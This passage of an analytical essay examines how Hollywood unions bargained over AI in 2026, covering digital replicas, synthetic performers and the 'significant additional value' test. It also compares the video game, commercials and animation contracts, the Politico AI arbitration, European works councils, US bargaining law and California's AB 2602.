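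Dalton (2026), in *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, put turnout at about 19%, half the 2023 figure, so about 17% of eligible members voted for the contract, compared with about 30% in 2023. Members may have been content or may have stopped paying attention, but the organised opposition of 2023 had clearly shrunk as a share of the vote.

Several of the new terms fix specific weaknesses in the 2023 contract. The comparison below draws on the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

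| Issue | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica that a studio did not create itself | Performer negotiates the price, with no minimum | At least the day-performer minimum, plus residuals where a live performance would earn them |
| Replica made from film footage, without a scan | Not explicitly covered | Same protections as a replica made from a scan |
| Changes that keep a scene "as scripted" | Unclear which script counts | Only a script the performer had received by the last day of performing the scene |
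| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Use during a strike | Allowed if the performer had consented beforehand | Barred where the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work |

The rule about scripts removes one of the worst ambiguities in the old contract. Previously, a studio could have filmed a scene, rewritten it, used a replica to perform the new version, and argued that the result was "as scripted". The union resolved this in bargaining, without having to wait for an arbitrator's ruling. It is unclear whether any studio had tried the argument.

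The new terms do less to address Sharma's objection about coercion. A studio now needs an "articulable business reason" to ask for a scan, which should discourage it from scanning everyone by default. But it does not have to tell the performer the reason automatically, and the terms do not stop it from hiring someone more willing to be scanned.

### Tilly Norwood and the price of a synthetic performer

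Bateman's objection led to the main argument of 2026. By then, Tilly Norwood, a character the press described as an AI actress, was a well-known example of a synthetic performer. SAG-AFTRA wanted a studio that used such a character to pay into a fund what it would have paid a union member for the role. People in the industry called this the "Tilly Tax". It would have removed the saving on the minimum fee, much as Article 72 does for an AI draft.

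The studios refused. Studio sources told TheWrap that the fee was a nonstarter because the use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The studios had given a similar reason for not bargaining with the writers over AI in 2023.

The union accepted a test instead. Studios declare that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role that a person would otherwise perform, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film or series. They must compare the synthetic with both a digital replica and a live actor. If a stunt is too dangerous for a person, for example, the studio must explain why it could not use a replica of an actor, who would have to consent and be paid. Crabtree-Ireland says replicas and synthetics differ little in what they can do. If he is right, few synthetics should pass the test.

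The studio must notify the union and bargain on a fixed schedule. If it breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages that are "not necessarily" limited to what an actor would have earned. Crabtree-Ireland expects the whole process to take about a month, which could disrupt a shooting schedule. He also argues that uncertainty about the outcome will deter studios.

The two sides did not define "significant additional value", according to TheWrap. A studio could argue that a cheaper cast adds value because it makes an otherwise unaffordable film possible. The union would reply that value means something on screen that an actor or replica cannot provide. Either reading is possible, although the stated preference for human performance supports the union's. The exception for characters with a human voice also remains, so a studio could avoid the test by hiring a voice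 actor.

A fixed fee would have been easier to enforce, since the union would only have had to show that the studio used a synthetic performer. The test could be stronger, because damages might exceed the fee, but its strength depends on how an arbitrator interprets three undefined words.

SAG-AFTRA also won the right to be told about paid licences to train public AI systems on its members' performances, with much the same limits as the writers' clause.

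The Directors Guild of America (DGA) completed the round when its members ratified a four-year deal on 25 June (Ray, 2026, *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump*). The DGA presents the deal as a set of changes to its 2023 agreement. That agreement recognised that AI is not a person but, as SAG-AFTRA noted at the time, did not address AI training.

### Did the unions lose leverage as AI improved?

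In 2026 the writers kept their AI protections, the actors added to theirs, and neither union had to strike. In 2023 some writers had argued that they had to win rules quickly, while the studios still needed writers. By that reasoning, the unions should have found AI harder to bargain over in 2026, after three years of rapid progress in the technology.

This is weak evidence against the simplest version of the argument, because even a weakened union can win a concession that matters little to the employer. The studios gave up little by restricting synthetic performers that they were not yet using. The slump also affected both sides' bargaining power for reasons unrelated to AI. Members had less work to fall back on, and studios with fewer productions had less to lose from a stoppage.

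Drescher's prediction holds up well for replicas. Most of the actors' gains on replicas amend an existing rule, and it is hard to see how the union could have negotiated over the meaning of "scripted" without the 2023 wording. The less favourable reading is more convincing for synthetic performers, which the studios refused to put a price on, and for AI scripts, where they left the main rules unchanged.

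The producers also got the longer contract they wanted. A four-year term is their first proposal listed in the writers' memorandum, and SAG-AFTRA says it agreed to the extra year only after the employers made it worthwhile. That term is longer than ChatGPT had existed when the unions signed. Dalton notes that the actors' vote rules out a repeat of the 2023 strikes, so until 2030 the unions must handle new uses of AI through meetings, case-by-case bargaining and arbitration. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer, told TheWrap that the rule on synthetics allows discussion "in real time on real projects" and could lay the groundwork for more concrete terms in the next contract.

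By December 2026, the actors' contract had been in force for only five months. *La IA divide a Hollywood* (Montañez Romero, 2026) reported in November that the union was still arguing generally that copying an actor's voice or image requires consent. Much now depends on how arbitrators interpret "significant additional value". Studios will easily justify almost any synthetic performer if a lower budget counts as value, but the rule will come close to the ban that Bateman wanted if arbitrators insist on something that neither an actor nor a replica could do.

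## Can the approach work outside Hollywood?

AI clauses have spread well beyond film and television. Hollywood's influence is clearest in the separate contracts that SAG-AFTRA negotiates for performers in video games, commercials and animation. Journalists and European service workers have also won AI terms, but Hollywood had less influence on those agreements, and in some cases none.

### Video games

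SAG-AFTRA's video game contract covers more than 2,500 people, including voice actors, stunt performers and the actors whose movements animate game characters, according to Fortune (2024). Talks on a new contract began in October 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and stalled over AI. On 26 July 2024 the union struck ten companies, including Activision, Electronic Arts and Take 2. SAG-AFTRA (2024) said the two sides had settled many other issues, but the companies would not clearly extend the AI protections to every performer under the contract. Crabtree-Ireland called it "stunning" that the companies had learned nothing from the 2023 strikes.

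Disney and Warner Bros. had accepted consent and pay rules for digital replicas in film eight months before the strike. Affiliates of both were still among the struck companies, so the precedent did not carry over even within a single corporate group.

During the strike, the union let other producers keep hiring its members if they signed interim contracts containing its AI terms. By September 2024, these contracts covered 80 games (ABC News, *Video game performers reach agreement with 80 video games on AI terms*). This suggests the terms were workable, at least for independent and lower-budget games, for which the union had designed one of the contracts. The large companies held out until June 2025, when they reached a tentative deal with the union and it suspended the strike (Michigan Public, 2025). By then the strike had lasted more than twice as long as the film actors' strike. Members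 approved the contract in July.

SAG-AFTRA's video game contract adapts the film rules to the way games use speech. According to *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, a company that uses a replica of an actor's voice pays by the line, defined as about ten words. The actor's consent must cover whether the replica will generate dialogue during play, as a chatbot does. For most uses, a company cannot obtain consent for future games when it first hires the actor.

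Within 90 days of a game's release, the company must also report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay. This gives SAG-AFTRA a record it can check, which Article 72 does not give the WGA.

The game contract also has gaps. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the replica rules apply only if the result is "objectively identifiable" as a particular performer, which the contract doesn't define. A company could argue that it owes nothing for a monster's growl built from an actor's recordings if nobody could recognise the actor. The firm also expects more producers to consider replicas made from material recorded outside the contract, because most uses of those replicas have no minimum price.

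### Commercials and animation

The commercials contract of 2025 contains the fee for synthetic performers that the film studios refused a year later. Advertisers agreed to it without a strike, according to the Joint Policy Committee (2025), which bargains for them. The union's summary of the contract (SAG-AFTRA) sets out how the fee works:

- If an advert shows at least one human actor on camera, the advertiser pays 1.5 session fees for each synthetic performer, plus any fees due for running the advert. A session fee is the basic payment for a day's filming.
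- If an advert shows no human actor, the advertiser must bargain in good faith over the amount.
- An advertiser may not use a synthetic performer "primarily or materially" to save money on performers. If it does, it owes everything a human would have earned in the role.

The fee for a synthetic performer goes to the union's benefit funds, since there is no individual to pay. On a one-day shoot, it is half a session fee more than the minimum for a live actor, although the advertiser still avoids costs such as travel and wardrobe. The terms are weakest for all-synthetic adverts, which displace the most actors and are the only kind without a fixed price. As in film, a character with a human voice does not count as synthetic.

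Advertisers also agreed not to train generative AI on work done under the contract without the union's consent, a rule that neither the writers nor the film actors have won. A performer's consent to new uses of a replica is suspended during a strike. The union won this protection in commercials and games before it won a similar one in film, so the contracts have influenced each other.

The union bargains with the AMPTP in television animation, as it does in film. Crabtree-Ireland said the union was able to "ride the wave of our strike victory" in the animation contract that members ratified in March 2024 (SAG-AFTRA (2024)). The negotiators had to change the film definitions because a cartoon voice may sound nothing like the actor's own. A voice replica now qualifies for protection if business records show whose recordings were used to make it. A replica made independently of a job also qualifies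 if it sounds like the character. A studio that creates a synthetic voice for any character, human or not, must notify the union and bargain over payment, but the contract sets no fee.

SAG-AFTRA members ratified a successor TV animation agreement in October 2026, which runs until June 2030 (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*). It adds the AI gains from the 2026 live-action contracts and keeps the terms specific to animation (Lang, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*).

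### The Politico arbitration

The clearest public example of a union enforcing an AI clause comes from journalism. The PEN Guild, a local unit of the NewsGuild, represents more than 225 journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News. Its first contract, ratified in 2024, requires Politico to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially change jobs or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must meet the newsroom's ethical standards and have human oversight.

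Politico then launched two AI products without following these steps. One posted live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on the homepage. The other generated 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers, citing journalists' work. No editor checked either product's output, and both published factual errors. The union first filed grievances in August 2024. On 26 November 2025, an arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). The arbitrator wrote that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match human accuracy.

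The two sides then negotiated a remedy. In May 2026 Politico agreed to close the report tool and not to bring back the live summaries, according to NewsGuild's *VICTORY* (2026). Both accounts are the union's own press releases and give only its side, but they show that a unit of a few hundred people, bargaining with a single employer, got two AI products withdrawn without a strike.

But it took 21 months, and the report tool apparently stayed available to subscribers throughout. A company that expected a product to earn its money within a year might have accepted that risk.

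The clause was fairly easy to enforce because it mostly concerned procedure. The union had to show that Politico gave no notice and that no editor reviewed the text, and both are matters of record. By contrast, the film actors will have to persuade an arbitrator that a synthetic performer lacks "significant additional value".

Neither press release credits Hollywood. A link is possible because the NewsGuild belongs to the Communications Workers of America, which published principles for bargaining over AI a few months after the writers' deal. Kinder's Brookings case study cites those principles as an example of unions acting early. But the timing alone doesn't show that the journalists borrowed anything from the writers.

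### Cleaners, banks and works councils in Europe

The cleaning platform Hilfr and Denmark's largest union, 3F, reached an agreement in 2024 on software that assigns jobs and rates workers. According to *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025), a survey by the EU agency Eurofound, the agreement makes all the platform's cleaners employees and requires Hilfr to explain and justify its algorithm's decisions. Cleaners can contest those decisions through the Danish system for labour disputes. They have no copyright or well-known likenesses to bargain with, and their concern is how software manages them rather than whether it copies them.

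European agreements on AI are still uncommon. The most widely quoted figure, which Eurofound repeats, is that 20% of service-sector unions have one. It comes from a survey of 148 union representatives in 32 countries by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, and the union federation UNI Europa. Only 90 representatives answered this question, so the 20% amounts to about 18 people. Oliver Philipp, a policy officer at the foundation, calls the survey non-representative and reports that 62% had no agreement. In Spain, official statistics for 2023 show that 110 of 1,773 collective agreements, or about 6%, had rules on introducing new technology of any kind.

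These counts understate workers' influence in countries with works councils, which all employees at a company elect, whether or not they belong to a union. A German works council cannot call a strike, but the law requires its agreement before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. An American union can strike but has no general right to approve new technology. IBM's German group has an agreement with its works council on how the company introduces and expands IT systems, including AI. Another German group-level agreement set up an ethics board to oversee compliance, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung.

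Belgium relies on consultation. Since 1983, an employer planning a major investment in technology has had to explain in writing what the technology is, why it is needed and how it will affect staff, and then discuss the consequences with their representatives. Workers get information early but have no veto. Recent talks in Belgian banking and insurance built on this rule.

### Must a US employer bargain over AI?

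An American employer may answer a union's AI proposal by saying that technology is a management decision. Federal law only partly supports this. Under the National Labor Relations Act, an employer generally cannot make changes to a mandatory subject of bargaining, such as wages, until talks have reached an agreement or a genuine deadlock. SAG-AFTRA sees AI as a mixture of mandatory and permissive subjects. It has long maintained that the use of a performer's replica is a mandatory subject, but in 2023 it conceded that it had no arbitration decisions on the point (SAG-AFTRA).

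Two Supreme Court cases set limits on what employers must bargain over. In *Fibreboard Paper Products v. NLRB* (1964), a manufacturer replaced its maintenance workers with a contractor's staff, who did the same work in the same plant. The Court held that the company had to bargain first, because it had changed who did the work but not the nature of its business. In a concurring opinion, Justice Potter Stewart warned against extending the ruling to decisions central to running a company, such as investing in labour-saving machinery.

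*First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981) concerned a cleaning company that ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed the staff who worked there. The Supreme Court said that an employer must bargain over such a decision only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. It ruled that the company did not have to bargain over the decision itself, only over its effects. The Court expressly left decisions about automation to be judged on their own facts in later cases.

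A replica that plays a scripted scene in an actor's place looks much like the contractor's staff in *Fibreboard*, because the studio is making the same film and has only found a cheaper way to fill the role. A publisher that buys an AI system to launch a new product is closer to Stewart's machine example. SAG-AFTRA's mixed answer therefore fits the case law better than a blanket claim by either side, but a union that relies on it faces years of litigation with an uncertain result.

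The duty to bargain over effects is more secure but less useful. It lets a union negotiate severance, retraining or transfers once the employer has decided to adopt a system, but not insist on human review of the system's output or a right to refuse to use it. Even on a mandatory subject, the employer has to negotiate but does not have to agree.

A clause like Politico's is valuable because it commits the employer to bargain, so the journalists did not have to prove that federal law entitled them to bargain over the summaries. Getting the first such clause is hard, because the employer may be free to refuse.

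### The workers without a contract

Most US workers have no union to negotiate limits on AI for them. Unions represented 10% of all workers and 6% of private-sector workers in 2023, according to Kinder's case study, and the rates were even lower in the three industries most exposed to AI. An October 2024 Brookings study by Kinder and her colleagues estimated that generative AI could affect at least half the tasks of more than 30% of workers. Those workers will not necessarily lose their jobs. If AI lets a lawyer draft contracts twice as fast, the lawyer may take on more clients, or the firm may hire fewer lawyers. Without a union, the firm alone decides how to use the time saved.

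Freelancers are even harder to reach. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites research by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, who found that freelancers in occupations highly exposed to AI, even those with strong records, lost both work and earnings after the release of ChatGPT and the main image generators. Hilfr's cleaners got out of this position by becoming employees, but the platform had to agree to it.

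Kinder proposes three changes. Labour law reform would make it easier to form a union. Sectoral bargaining, perhaps limited to AI at first, would spare unions a separate campaign at every company. Works councils would give employees a say in how their employer introduces technology even where they have no union.

Each of these would help, but Kinder acknowledges that reform bills have stalled in the Senate and works councils and sectoral bargaining face resistance from employers and some unions. She sees more hope in the states, though federal law leaves them little room to change the rules for private-sector unions. Her remedies also weaken the case for contracts as a way around slow legislatures, because extending bargaining to most workers exposed to AI would require Congress to pass a new law.

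### Costs, outsiders and the case for statute

Some critics object that AI clauses raise costs and delay useful tools, and the delay can matter. Marciniak describes Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of 5,172 customer-support agents, in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%. The least experienced agents improved most. A union that blocked such a tool would have hurt customers and many of its own members.

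Few of the clauses block anything outright, and 60 days' notice is a modest delay. The commercials contract goes further by penalising advertisers' use of synthetic performers mainly to save money. The critics have a point here, because that rule deliberately gives up a saving to protect jobs. On the other side, Sandrine Cazes of the OECD reports that among European companies that adopt AI, those with worker representation offer better working conditions. But this is a correlation, and well-run companies may simply be more likely to have both worker representation and good conditions.

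Unions also bargain for their members, whose interests may differ from the public's. Politico's readers benefited when its journalists enforced editorial standards. The union's lawyer, Amos Laor, argued that those standards are part of journalists' labour rights because their reputations depend on them. The interests overlap less in advertising, where the fee for a synthetic performer supports members' benefit funds, but the contract's AI terms don't require advertisers to tell viewers that the person on screen doesn't exist.

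The agreements don't bind employers that never signed them. SAG-AFTRA's membership rules extend the union's reach a little by forbidding members to license their replicas for non-union work, but a company can still hire a non-member.

A statute can cover performers who have no union contract, and California passed one in September 2024. The law, AB 2602, applies to contract terms that let a company use a digital replica in place of work the performer would have done in person. Such a term is unenforceable if it lacks a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer to negotiate it nor a union contract covering replicas. The 2023 actors' contract also contains that phrase, and SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects game companies that comply with the union's contract to be well prepared for similar state laws.

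California's statute covers performers who have never belonged to a union, but it gives them less than the contract gives members. It sets no minimum pay and requires no usage reports, and a vague clause can still bind a performer whose lawyer negotiated it. The statute's timing also complicates the claim that bargaining is faster than legislation. California enacted it ten months after the film actors reached their deal, and it took effect in January 2025, when the video game performers were still on strike for a contract.
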